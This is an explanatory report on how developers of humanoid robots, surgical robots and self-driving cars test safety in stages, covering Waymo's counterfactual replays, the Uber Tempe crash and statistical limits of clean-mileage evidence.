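A home can have children, pets and loose rugs, and the people in it have usually had no safety training. The draft of ISO 25785-1 and ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of ISO 10218, both exclude household robots. Agility intends to put its robots in homes last. Its chairman, Damion Shelton, told US senators in his *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness* (2026) that experience in controlled workplaces was the fastest and most responsible route to general-purpose robots. He added that the industry owed the public "a solid safety argument backed by data".

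1X, a humanoid developer with Norwegian roots, chose to start with homes. In October 2025 it opened orders for Neo, a $20,000 household robot, and promised the first deliveries for 2026. The company relies on a light, soft machine instead of a barrier. Neo weighs 66 pounds and has a padded body, and its motors pull on tendons, so its limbs give way more easily than a stiff factory arm. If Neo's center of mass fell 0.8 meters, it would release about 235 joules, which is a fifth of the figure for Digit 5 but still about 150 times the 2016 limit for a blow to the chest.

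1X also restricts Neo's tasks, telling The Wall Street Journal that the robot would not pick up anything too hot, heavy or sharp. The company advertises that Neo can lift more than 150 pounds, so the restriction on heavy objects comes from its software rather than its hardware. A weaker motor would enforce the same limit even if the software failed, but it would make the robot less useful.

The human safeguard is a remote operator. When Neo can't do a chore, the owner can book a 1X employee, who sees through the robot's cameras and moves its body. The owner has to approve the session and can mark rooms as off limits, and lights on the robot show when someone is controlling it. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried Neo in 2025, a person operated it remotely for every task, and loading three items into a dishwasher took five minutes.

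This operator does the work, supervises the machine and supplies examples from which the software can learn. Unlike a safety driver, who sits in the car and shares its danger, Neo's operator sees only what the cameras show, after a delay, and may not notice a toddler behind the robot. Unlike a fence, remote operation also lets a stranger look into the home and might let an intruder take over the connection. Shelton told the senators that security researchers had found a flaw in a Chinese humanoid that allowed such a takeover. Shelton's company competes with Chinese manufacturers, but the warning applies to any robot that accepts commands from outside.

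Other developers have limited the robot's body or job more tightly. Weave Robotics, a California startup, designed its Isaac 0 to fold laundry from a fixed position, so it can't fall on anyone. Remote staff make brief corrections when it gets stuck. Sunday Robotics put its household robot, Memo, on a wheeled base that stays upright without power, and planned to begin trials in about 50 homes in late 2026. Both companies gave up stair climbing so that they could safely cut the robot's power.

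The clearest results of 2026 come from workplaces. At one GXO warehouse in Georgia, for instance, Digit has moved more than 100,000 bins. There is much less evidence from homes. In October, *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) still described 1X and its rivals by their large pre-orders, which measure demand, not safety. The article also quoted Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit as saying that humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in the systems that collect failures and learn from them. iMerit sells services of this kind, so it has an interest in that claim, but the claim is consistent with how few homes have had long tests of these robots.

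### The lawsuit against Figure

A lawsuit against Figure, a California company that develops humanoids for factories and homes, concerns who decides whether a robot is ready. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued in federal court in November 2025, two months after the company dismissed him. According to CNBC, Gruendel says he warned executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleges that Figure showed investors a safety plan and gutted it after they invested.

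Figure answered that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and that his claims were falsehoods it would discredit in court. The complaint gives only one side, so it can't establish what happened. But it describes a risk for any developer that writes its own conditions for moving to the next stage, because the people who want to move on can also change the conditions. Agility and 1X face this risk too, since they write most of their own conditions.

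### Google DeepMind's layers

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, supplies AI models called Gemini Robotics that can control robots made by other companies, so it can't rely on the design of one particular body for safety. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* sorts the laboratory's safeguards into semantic, physical and operational layers and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer has holes, but a hazard causes an accident only if it passes through a hole in every layer.

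Semantic safeguards concern the meaning of a situation. A force limit would not stop a robot from putting a plastic bowl on a hot stove, because the robot may be able to do so without hitting anything. The model has to recognize that the bowl will melt. In one of DeepMind's examples, the model identifies the risk of a shock in a video of a child near an electrical outlet and estimates the last moment at which someone could intervene.

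Physical safeguards, such as collision avoidance and limits on speed and force, control the robot's movement. Operational safeguards are the procedures and people around the robot, including operator training and rules about who may enter the test area. Barriers and pendants do little good if staff leave the gate open or the pendant out of reach.

The layers multiply their protection only if they fail for different reasons. If two layers each miss one hazard in 100 and their failures are independent, both will miss the same hazard one time in 10,000. If both rely on one camera and a box blocks its view, they fail together, and the combined miss rate may be close to one in 100. Agility tries to avoid this problem with a separate safety controller, although its human detection still needs a clear view.

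DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 can detect people who enter the robot's working area and stop the robot, but DeepMind states that this is research and not a guaranteed safety-rated system. DeepMind has not tested its models on every type of robot and makes users responsible for operating them safely. A company that adopts such a model must therefore still provide its own barrier or something equally dependable.

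### Surgical robots

With most surgical robots today, a surgeon at a console controls every movement. The staged tests are for software that would take over some of those movements. A surgical robot can't keep its distance from people because it is built to cut tissue, so researchers control the risk mainly by changing what it operates on.

| Stage | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
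| Model | Repeatable practice on plastic or silicone organs | Tissue that stretches, slips and tears |
| Animal tissue | Real organs, each slightly different | Breathing, a heartbeat and bleeding |
| Living animal | Movement, blood loss and recovery afterward | Human anatomy and human disease |
| Supervised human patient | The real operation, with a surgeon ready to take over | How the robot performs without that surgeon |

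In July 2025, Ji Woong Kim and colleagues reported in *Science Robotics* on a second-stage experiment at Johns Hopkins University, in which a robot carried out one phase of a gallbladder removal without human help. The robot had to complete a sequence of 17 tasks to find the duct and the artery that lead to the gallbladder, clip each one and cut it.

The researchers trained the system on recordings of people performing these steps on pig organs. One part of the software processes the camera images and generates a short instruction in plain language, such as to place the next clip. A second part turns the instruction into movements. If a grip goes wrong, the first part can generate a correction, and a surgeon can also correct the robot by voice.

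The team then tested the robot on eight gallbladders from dead pigs that it had not seen before. It completed all the tasks on all eight. It was slower than an expert surgeon, but its results were comparable. The team also changed its starting position and added dyes that looked like blood, and it still succeeded.

Eight successes are impressive for a task this complex, but they are weak evidence about rare failures. A robot that failed on one gallbladder in ten would still have a 43 percent chance of completing all eight. Dye also doesn't reproduce bleeding. In a living animal, a badly placed clip can fill the view with blood within seconds, and stopping at that moment does not make the patient safe, because someone still has to close the artery.

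Some of the same researchers had reached the living-animal stage earlier with a different robot. In 2022 their Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot joined sections of intestine in four living pigs under human supervision. It needed specially marked tissue and followed a plan made in advance. The gallbladder system could adapt to unmarked organs, so its developers had to go back to testing on dead tissue, as a self-driving company brings back the safety driver for a new area. The team said it next aimed to cover more types of surgery and perform a complete operation autonomously.

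Robots have already cut bone autonomously in human patients, which is much easier than cutting soft tissue. Since the 1990s, Robodoc has milled the cavity for a hip implant in the thigh bone while a surgeon watches with a stop button. The bone is rigid and clamped, so it stays in its planned position. If the surgeon presses the button, the cutter stops and nothing gets worse while the team decides what to do. In soft-tissue surgery, the patient can get worse after the robot stops, so the supervising surgeon has to be able to finish the operation as well as halt it.

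### No common mile

Self-driving companies all count miles, though they disagree about how to interpret them. Robots that work beside people have no common unit. Agility reports hours, GXO reports bins, and Figure reported about 1,250 hours and more than 90,000 loaded parts at the end of a trial in a BMW factory in 2025. None of these figures shows how often a person was within the robot's reach, which matters most once the barriers are gone. An hour beside an empty aisle, for example, counts the same as an hour in a busy kitchen.

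In Machine Design's *In Robotics Adoption, Safety Is Just as Important as Capability*, Chuchu Fan, who studies safe autonomous systems at MIT, says developers have kept robots away from people because they could not prove them safe, so they have little data on how robots behave near people over long periods. Running the robots long enough to find rare failures is expensive and may still miss them.

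A human baseline, the rate at which people cause harm doing the same work, is also missing. Workplace statistics mostly record workers' own injuries, such as strained backs, and seldom how often one worker drops a load on another. Nobody counts how often people hurt others while doing housework. Surgery comes closest to having a baseline, because hospitals count operations and know that surgeons injure the bile duct in a few of every thousand gallbladder removals. But a robot would need to complete thousands of operations to show that it does better, and the Johns Hopkins system has done one phase of the operation on eight organs.

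## What a test shows while the safeguard is still in place

Until its first driverless trip, a company has to use tests off the road and supervised driving to work out how its car would behave alone. During supervised driving, a good safety driver prevents the events that would show this.

### What each kind of test leaves out

The simulated world a car drives through never matches the real one exactly. Humnabadkar, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* that small differences in sensor noise, weather and traffic behavior can make software perform worse on the road than in the simulator.

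A simulator can also get timing wrong. A car's programs need time to process each new batch of sensor data, but a simulator can wait for them to finish, so the simulated car may react sooner than the real one. Waymo corrects for this by slowing each simulated program to nearly its longest running time on the road, as Kusano, Beatty and colleagues explain in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). The company also ran one large test about ten times with the same software, and the results barely changed. This suggests that the simulator is consistent, but it doesn't show that the simulator is accurate, because an error such as making fog too thin would affect every run in the same way.

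Hardware tests connect the car's real computers, or the whole vehicle, to a simulated road. They can reveal a network that is too slow or a backup brake that fails to engage, but if the sensor data is artificial, they can't show whether a low sun will blind the cameras.

On a closed course the sensors, brakes and tires are real. Before each driverless launch, Waymo reruns about 70 of its simulated scenarios on a track with pedestrian and cyclist mannequins, and lets the car carry on even if it is about to hit one. The simulator must predict at least as many collisions as happen on the track. This is a sensible check, but it works only with targets that a car can hit safely, so it provides little evidence of how well the simulator handles a truck at highway speed. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025), which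 studies how to apply the UN's testing method, also concludes that simulation models need physical tests to validate them.

Public roads present a self-driving car with situations that a closed course leaves out, but the safety driver's interventions change the outcome. If the driver brakes for a cyclist, the crash record is the same whether the software was about to brake or had not detected the cyclist at all.

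### Replaying the drive without the safety driver

Counterfactual simulation is a way to tell those two cases apart. It is a computer replay that estimates what would have happened if the human had not intervened. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how Waymo does it:

1. The car records its position, speed and acceleration up to the takeover, along with what its sensors detected.
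2. Engineers load the recording into a simulator and let the driving software carry on for a few seconds.
3. They compare the car's simulated path with the recorded paths of everyone else. If the car never occupies the same place as another road user at the same time, they count no collision.
4. If the two do overlap, the engineers replace the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would have reacted, including the delay before braking or swerving.
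5. If the two still touch, the engineers estimate the severity from what the car hit or what hit it, the speed and the angle.

Step 4 is necessary because the other people on the road were reacting to the safety driver. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a test car that slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The safety driver decides the pedestrian is not going to cross and takes over to keep the car moving, so the driver behind never brakes. If the replay slowed the test car but left the car behind on its recorded path, it would show a rear-end crash that an alert driver would have avoided.

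For its published results, Waymo replayed each takeover with the software the car was running at the time. Newer software would probably have done better, partly because engineers had already used those takeovers to improve it. The older version gives a fairer estimate of how the tested car would have behaved.

### Waymo's 47 contacts

Waymo's 2020 paper was the first to publish every real and simulated contact over millions of miles, including contacts as minor as a pedestrian walking into a parked car. It covers 6.1 million miles with a safety driver around Phoenix in 2019, plus 65,000 driverless miles from the start of 2019 to September 2020. The roads had speed limits of up to 45 miles per hour.

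| Expected severity | Real contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | 14 | 16 |
| At least a 10 percent chance of a minor injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| The same, but severe enough to set off an airbag in any vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Anything worse | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The safety drivers appear to have prevented 27 contacts and softened two others. For those two, Waymo counted the more severe simulated version. Only 20 contacts really happened, or one in about 310,000 miles. Adding the 27 that occurred only in simulation raises the rate to one in about 130,000 miles. The real contacts include only three of the eight most severe events.

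The replay changes the kinds of collision as well as the number. Of the 16 rear-end collisions, 14 happened on the road, usually because another driver ran into a Waymo car that had stopped or slowed, which a safety driver can do little to prevent. But of the 15 collisions between crossing or turning vehicles, 14 happened only in simulation. In four of them, another car tried to pass on the right while the Waymo car was preparing to turn right, and each time the safety driver took over. A developer that studied only the real crashes would have focused on rear-end collisions and might have missed the problem with right turns.

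Other people broke a traffic rule or made some other error in nearly all of the 47 events. The most severe was a simulated crash with a car that turned left across the Waymo car's path. The software braked fully but slowed the car by only 12 miles per hour before the impact. Waymo's car caused encouragingly few of these events, but a passenger would be hurt just as badly in a crash that was someone else's fault.

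### Where the replay can go wrong

The weakest assumption is about how other people will react. Suppose the test car stops across a lane while another driver is approaching at 30 miles per hour (44 feet per second) from 110 feet away. Hard braking takes about 48 feet. If the driver reacts in 1.25 seconds, their car travels 55 feet before it begins to brake and stops about 7 feet short of the test car. If the driver takes half a second longer to react, their car hits the test car at about 17 miles per hour.

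For the 2020 results, Waymo modeled a single reaction to each situation. With the faster reaction time, the model would produce no collisions in this example, however many times the situation came up. But if one in ten real drivers had the slower reaction time, 100 such takeovers would have led to about ten crashes. Schwall and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities to the outcomes instead, so that each of these takeovers would count as a tenth of a collision.

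Simulations can also show collisions that would not have happened. In one simulated event, a car came toward the Waymo vehicle on the wrong side of the road at night. The simulated Waymo stopped in its lane, and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour. Waymo assumed that the other driver was too drunk or tired to swerve, but that driver might have swerved at the last moment.

Waymo did not simulate what might happen after the first impact, such as a spin into oncoming traffic. It defends this with police data showing that no later collision was worse than the first in 99 percent of vehicle-to-vehicle crashes and 95 percent of fatal ones. The omission therefore matters more for fatal crashes than for minor ones.

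Waymo owns the software, the simulator and the models of human behavior, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis. But readers can check some of the reasoning, because the paper describes the events by type and includes diagrams of the most severe ones. The paper also states that 6.1 million miles is far too little driving to estimate how often the car would cause serious injuries.

### Why takeover counts say little

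A drop in takeovers may not mean that a car is getting safer, because most takeovers have nothing to do with danger. Waymo found that more than 99.9 percent of its takeovers would not have led to contact. If that share holds for the Phoenix miles, the 27 prevented contacts came from at least 27,000 takeovers. A change in the total would mostly reflect takeovers that did not prevent a contact.

The total also depends on who is driving and where. A cautious safety driver takes over early, there are more reasons to take over on a busy street, and a company can reduce its count by testing on easy roads. Definitions also differ: Waymo's figure includes every time the car left automated mode, while some California rules cover only certain safety-related takeovers. If a regulator or the press ranked companies by takeovers, managers would have a reason to tell drivers to wait longer before intervening,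 which would make the tests more dangerous.

The safety driver took control of the Uber car twice in the 20 minutes before it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, according to the US crash investigators' report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The first time, the system alerted her that it was switching off, and she took the wheel and switched it back on ten seconds later. The second takeover would be equal to the first in a count of takeovers, even though she began to steer only 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

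Individual takeovers are still valuable. Waymo replays each one, uses the bad ones to change its software, and keeps them all as tests for later versions.

### Testing against an attentive driver

A replay has to start from something that happened to a test car. To test emergencies its cars may never have faced, Waymo creates scenarios in which another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light, and the software has to respond. Waymo calls this collision avoidance testing. Kusano and colleagues explain that Waymo runs the same scenarios with a computer model of a human driver and compares the results.

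The model driver is sober and already looking at the danger when it develops. No real driver is always that attentive, since everyone sometimes glances at a mirror or reaches for something. Waymo based the model's reaction times on recordings of real drivers who had their eyes on the road. The model can brake, swerve left or swerve right, and Waymo counts whichever works best, although a real driver would have to choose without knowing which that was. Waymo tested the model in reconstructions of fatal crashes, in the role of the driver responding to someone else's mistake, and it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent.

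To prepare for driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, Waymo tested its software in more than 13,000 scenarios, nearly half of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. It sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. To pass, the software had to do at least as well as the model in every group, both in the number of collisions and in the number likely to cause serious injury, and it did. Requiring a pass in every group prevents a developer from making up for poor results with pedestrians by doing well with parked cars.

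Waymo chooses the model's reaction time, so it can make the test easier or harder. It set a stricter standard for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles, which is reasonable because they are easier to injure. Passing doesn't establish a crash rate, because Waymo favors scenarios that are neither trivial nor hopeless and doesn't weight them by how often they occur on the road. It tests sensor failures separately. The test ignores any further crash an evasive maneuver might cause, so a car that swerved around a child and was then hit by a bus might still pass.

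Waymo checked its library of scenarios against its supervised driving. Reviewers looked at 419 simulated collisions that followed takeovers and found that 106 of them, or 25 percent, resembled nothing in the library. In 46 of those, a vehicle left a driveway or parking space in a way the engineers had not foreseen. Waymo added scenarios to cover the gaps, but more probably remained, since the reviewers could find only those that had already led to a takeover. Finding so many gaps after years of work is a good argument for keeping a safety driver in the car while the search continues.

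The scores need interpretation. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new version of Waymo's software had more simulated collisions than the old one because it braked hard where the old one had driven past at close range. Waymo's engineers considered the new behavior more cautious and, since the software still passed the test, left it unchanged. They may well have been right, but an outsider would have to trust their judgment that the new version drove better despite its worse score.

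### An outside test in Michigan

A group at the University of Michigan has designed a two-part safety test that an outsider can run without seeing a company's code (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driver's license exam. The Driving Intelligence Test puts the car in simulated traffic for many miles and estimates how often it would crash.

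For the competency test, the group chose 14 skills, such as making a left turn across traffic or responding to a car that cuts in. It used recordings of human drivers to set the difficulty. In a high-risk cut-in, for example, the car has to brake harder than drivers did in 99 percent of recorded cases. The tester runs each case three times, and the car fails the skill if it collides in any run.

Measuring a crash rate is harder, because ordinary traffic produces so few crashes that even a simulator would take too long. The Michigan group therefore uses importance sampling: it makes the surrounding drivers behave dangerously more often, then corrects for this in the result. Suppose drivers normally run a certain red light once in 10,000 approaches, and the simulator makes them do it once in 10. The tester counts each resulting crash as one-thousandth of a crash, which is the normal probability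 divided by the raised one (0.0001 ÷ 0.1). If 10,000 simulated approaches produce 50 crashes, the estimated rate is five per million approaches. Without importance sampling, the simulator would need an average of 200,000 approaches to produce one crash.

The correction is accurate only if the normal probability it uses is accurate. If real drivers run that light twice as often as the model assumes, the true rate is twice the estimate. The group checked its simulated town with only human drivers and got 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records. This check doesn't show how people would respond to a robot that hesitates or stops in unexpected places.

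Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied the test to Autoware.Universe, a free driving system that researchers often use. Autoware passed six of the 14 skills. It collided in 79 percent of cases where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, but in none where the pedestrian used one. It also failed the left turn across traffic, though it collided in fewer than 3 percent of cases. Both results count as failures, so the collision rates are more useful than the score. Autoware passed several other skills by being extremely cautious. It overreacted to about four in five cars that cut in, which could cause problems for drivers behind it.

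In simulated traffic, Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. The test also exposed faults nobody had planned to look for. In one small roundabout, the software sometimes froze when another car edged in at a particular moment. The group reported this to the developers, who fixed it.

The result isn't evidence about Waymo or other commercial robotaxis, which may be much better than Autoware. It also covers only the software's decisions, because the group bypassed the part of Autoware that interprets sensor data and gave the rest of the software the exact positions of everything around the vehicle. With real cameras, the software would probably have crashed more often.

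The researchers also tried the method on a track, using a Tesla running version 12.5.5 of the Full Self-Driving software. The Tesla faced a robotic platform that carried either a dummy car or a dummy child, and it passed all ten cases, which covered two skills. The group rightly presents this as a demonstration, because a car that failed one such case in five would still have about an 11 percent chance of passing all ten. The trial shows that a tester can assess a commercial car without the manufacturer's data, which could help a regulator that doesn't want to rely on company reports.

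### How the safeguards failed in Tempe

The safety driver protects the public while a developer gathers this evidence. Before March 2018, Uber doesn't seem to have seriously tested whether that protection worked. The table combines data from the car with video of the safety driver in the last seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the safety driver did |
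|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicted no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognized an imminent collision and held back from braking for one second | Looked up about a second before impact |
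| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control | Began to steer |

The software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time it changed its classification, so it kept losing track of where she was heading. It also didn't allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's safety drivers met them routinely. Uber had built in the one-second pause deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and it relied on the safety driver to deal with real emergencies. But the system didn't warn the driver when the pause began.

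Volvo had equipped the car with collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled both whenever its own software was driving, because its radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour before impact in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

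Until the fall of 2017, a second operator sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then removed the second operator, gave the note-taking to the safety driver, who could do it on a tablet, and used the change to put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. The NTSB accepted that the tablet made note-taking simpler, but found that the change gave the driver more to do and left nobody to notice when she stopped watching the road.

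Uber had thus given up three protections: a second observer in the car, Volvo's emergency braking and full braking by its own software. It depended on the safety driver to make up for all of them, but she was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads that night, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid hitting Herzberg or at least lessen the impact.

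Before the crash, Uber's cars had driven the 11-mile test route about 50,000 times, or more than half a million miles. The trips without a serious crash showed that the software and the people watching it had coped so far, but not what would happen when the software failed while the person was looking elsewhere.

### Measuring the person in the driver's seat

A developer can measure how closely its safety drivers watch the road. If dangerous errors came at random and needed an immediate response, a driver who looked away 34 percent of the time would miss about a third of them. A company that had assumed its drivers missed only 1 error in 100 would be underestimating its risk by a factor of about 34.

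Uber could have found this out from the camera facing the driver in each car, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against phone use. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. Because supervisors checked so rarely, they probably missed many more. The driver in the Tempe crash had never been in trouble and had received a performance award a few months earlier.

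The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Better software can make this problem worse because it gives the driver less to do. A safety driver who was reliable in the first month of testing may therefore be much less reliable in the twelfth, when the program looks ready for its next stage because errors have fallen.

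Training doesn't show whether safety drivers will stay alert on the road. Uber's course lasted three weeks and included sessions on a closed track with moving dummies, but trainees on a track expect something to go wrong, unlike a driver on a familiar loop late in the evening. Camera recordings from ordinary shifts are better evidence. By 2020, Waymo was continually monitoring its safety drivers for drowsiness and restricting their phone use.

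### What changed after the crash

Uber stopped all its road tests the next day and resumed them nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour. It brought back the second person, whose job now explicitly included watching the road as well as taking notes. A new camera system chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Nobody could spend more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat, and drivers had to take a break after two.

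Engineers moved Uber's radar to a different frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. They also removed the one-second pause and changed the software to keep an object's past positions even when its classification changed. When Uber replayed the Tempe crash in simulation with the new version, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and never reached Herzberg. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed the specific fault, but weaker evidence that the car would avoid the next unexpected pedestrian, because the engineers knew which crash they had to prevent.

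Uber also created a separate safety department and let any employee ask for testing to stop. At the time of the crash, it had no such department, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight.

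In its report, the NTSB urged Arizona to make every company apply before testing, with a plan for dealing with inattentive drivers, and to have experts review each application. The state had not created such a process in the 20 months since the crash. The NTSB also asked federal regulators to make safety reports compulsory and to check whether each company was monitoring its drivers properly.

Uber said removing the pause had not increased false alarms. But it had tested this only at speeds up to 25 miles per hour, and the car in Tempe was traveling at about 44 when it first detected Herzberg. At the higher speed, a car has to react to objects much farther away, where its sensors are less certain, so Uber would have needed to measure false alarms again before returning to roads like the one where she died.

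## How much trouble-free operation justifies the next stage

For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who test self-driving systems at nine companies in six countries, and asked how they know when they have tested enough. One tester compares the results with requirements set before the tests began. Another uses staggered releases, each with a mileage target, and checks that the car keeps behaving as expected as it covers more miles. Two said they rely partly on engineering experience when it is unclear whether they have tested enough, and two said that time and resources affect how much they test.

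The researchers found no universal criterion in the interviews. One tester, who also sets out the evidence in structured safety arguments, still found it hard to say how much road driving shows that a system is mature. The researchers interviewed only nine people, seven of whom they found through their own contacts, and none worked in the United States, so the answers may not describe companies such as Waymo. But Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) also report in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that there is no widely accepted amount of testing. Statistics can show how strong the evidence from a given mileage is, but they can't set the criterion.

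### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose a car has the same small chance, r, of a serious event in every mile. Its chance of completing one mile without an event is 1 − r, and its chance of completing n miles without one is (1 − r)^n, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. When rn equals 3, that chance is 5 percent. A car with a rate above 3/n would complete n miles without an event less than one time in 20. If a car completes them, its developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/n.

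California requires 50,000 supervised miles before a car's first driverless permit. Even if nothing went wrong, those miles would show only that the rate of problems is below 3/50,000, or one in about 16,700 miles. American drivers have about one reported crash in 526,000 miles, according to figures in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016). A car that crashed ten times as often would still have a 39 percent chance of completing the 50,000 miles without a crash.

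Deaths are much rarer, so ruling out a high death rate takes much more driving. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) puts the US rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive about 294 million miles without a death, nearly 5,900 times California's minimum.

Kalra and Paddock published the classic version of this calculation for the research institute RAND. They used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. At the same pace, a fleet of 3,000, roughly the size of Waymo's in spring 2026, could do it in five months. But the company would have to put all those cars on the road before it knew the answer.

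The figure of 275 million miles also applies only if there are no deaths. After one death, a company would need about 435 million miles to make the same claim. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, it would need to observe 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

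The 95 percent limits how often a bad car passes the test. It is not the probability that a car that passes is safe. If 20 companies each brought a car that averaged one serious event per 16,700 miles, we would expect one of them to complete 50,000 miles without a serious event, and its record would look as good as a perfect car's.

### How fast exposure can grow

Before starting the next stage, a developer needs to estimate how likely the next m miles are to be trouble-free, given that the last n were. Bayesian inference can provide this estimate. The developer starts with a "prior", which specifies how likely each possible event rate is before the test, and then gives more weight to the rates that fit the results.

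The simplest choice is a flat prior, which treats every rate as equally likely. After n clean miles, each rate r gets a weight of e^(−rn), the chance that a car with that rate would have produced the clean record. Averaging the chance of m more clean miles, e^(−rm), over those weights gives a short formula:

chance that the next m miles are clean = n / (n + m)

Suppose ten test cars each drive 500 miles a week and complete 50,000 trouble-free miles in ten weeks. The chance of another trouble-free week, or 5,000 miles, is 50,000/55,000, or about 91 percent. If the company expands to 100 cars, the next week adds 50,000 miles and the chance of a trouble-free week drops to 50 percent. The chance drops even though the software is no worse, because the larger fleet drives as many miles in one week as the original ten cars drove in ten.

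To have a 90 percent chance of finishing each stage without an event, a developer could add at most one-ninth to its total miles at each stage. Doubling the total would take about seven stages, and the chance of finishing all seven without an event is 0.9^7, or 48 percent. Splitting the same miles into smaller stages therefore does almost nothing to prevent the first event, but it can reduce how many miles the cars drive with a fault before the company parks them. If that takes a day, ten cars drive about 700 more miles with the fault, and 100 cars drive about 7,000.

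These percentages depend heavily on the prior. A flat prior over rates from zero to one event per mile implies a 99 percent chance that the car has a serious event more than once every 100 miles, and no company would put such a car on the street. The 50,000 clean miles rule out rates that high, but people can still reasonably disagree about lower ones. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, gives the second 50,000 miles a 71 percent chance of being clean instead of 50 percent. An engineer who was sure, for other reasons, that the rate was one in 500,000 miles would put the chance at 90 percent.

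### Asking for less prior belief

Few people can defend a complete prior, so researchers at City, University of London and their colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only beliefs they can justify, such as 80 percent confidence that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with this statement gives the most pessimistic prediction.

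The worst case is a moderately rare fault. A common fault would probably have appeared already, and an extremely rare one probably won't appear in the next stage either. Suppose the assessor starts out 80 percent confident that the car has no fault, the car completes 50,000 clean miles, and the next stage is three times as long. A fault close to the worst case would have had a 60 percent chance of staying hidden so far. Its chance of staying hidden through all 200,000 miles is 0.6 to the fourth power, or 13 percent. The chance that the next stage is clean is then (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.13) divided by (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60), or about 90 percent.

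Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) use this method in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* to decide how quickly a fleet may grow. The table gives some of their results. Each percentage is how confident an assessor must have been, before the first mile, that the system had no dangerous faults.

| Next period, compared with the clean record so far | For a 90 percent chance of no mishap | For 95 percent | For 99 percent |
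|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth as long | 26 percent | 50 percent | 86 percent |
| Half as long | 52 percent | 72 percent | 93 percent |
| Equally long | 67 percent | 82 percent | 96 percent |
| Three times as long | 80 percent | 90 percent | 98 percent |
| 100 times as long | 89 percent | 95 percent | 99 percent |

In the bottom row, the assessor must start with almost as much confidence as they want to end with, so the clean record adds almost nothing. It adds much more in the upper rows. An assessor who gives the system only even odds of being free of dangerous faults can still be 95 percent confident of a clean period one-fifth as long as the record. Each clean period then lengthens the record and so justifies a longer next period, a process that Bishop and colleagues call "confidence bootstrapping".

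Airlines already introduce new aircraft in a similar way. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000 flights, while an aircraft type may make 100 million or more over its lifetime. Nobody can have enough evidence for all those flights at the start, but regulators need confidence only in the few aircraft that will fly in the first six months. Flights in those months then provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

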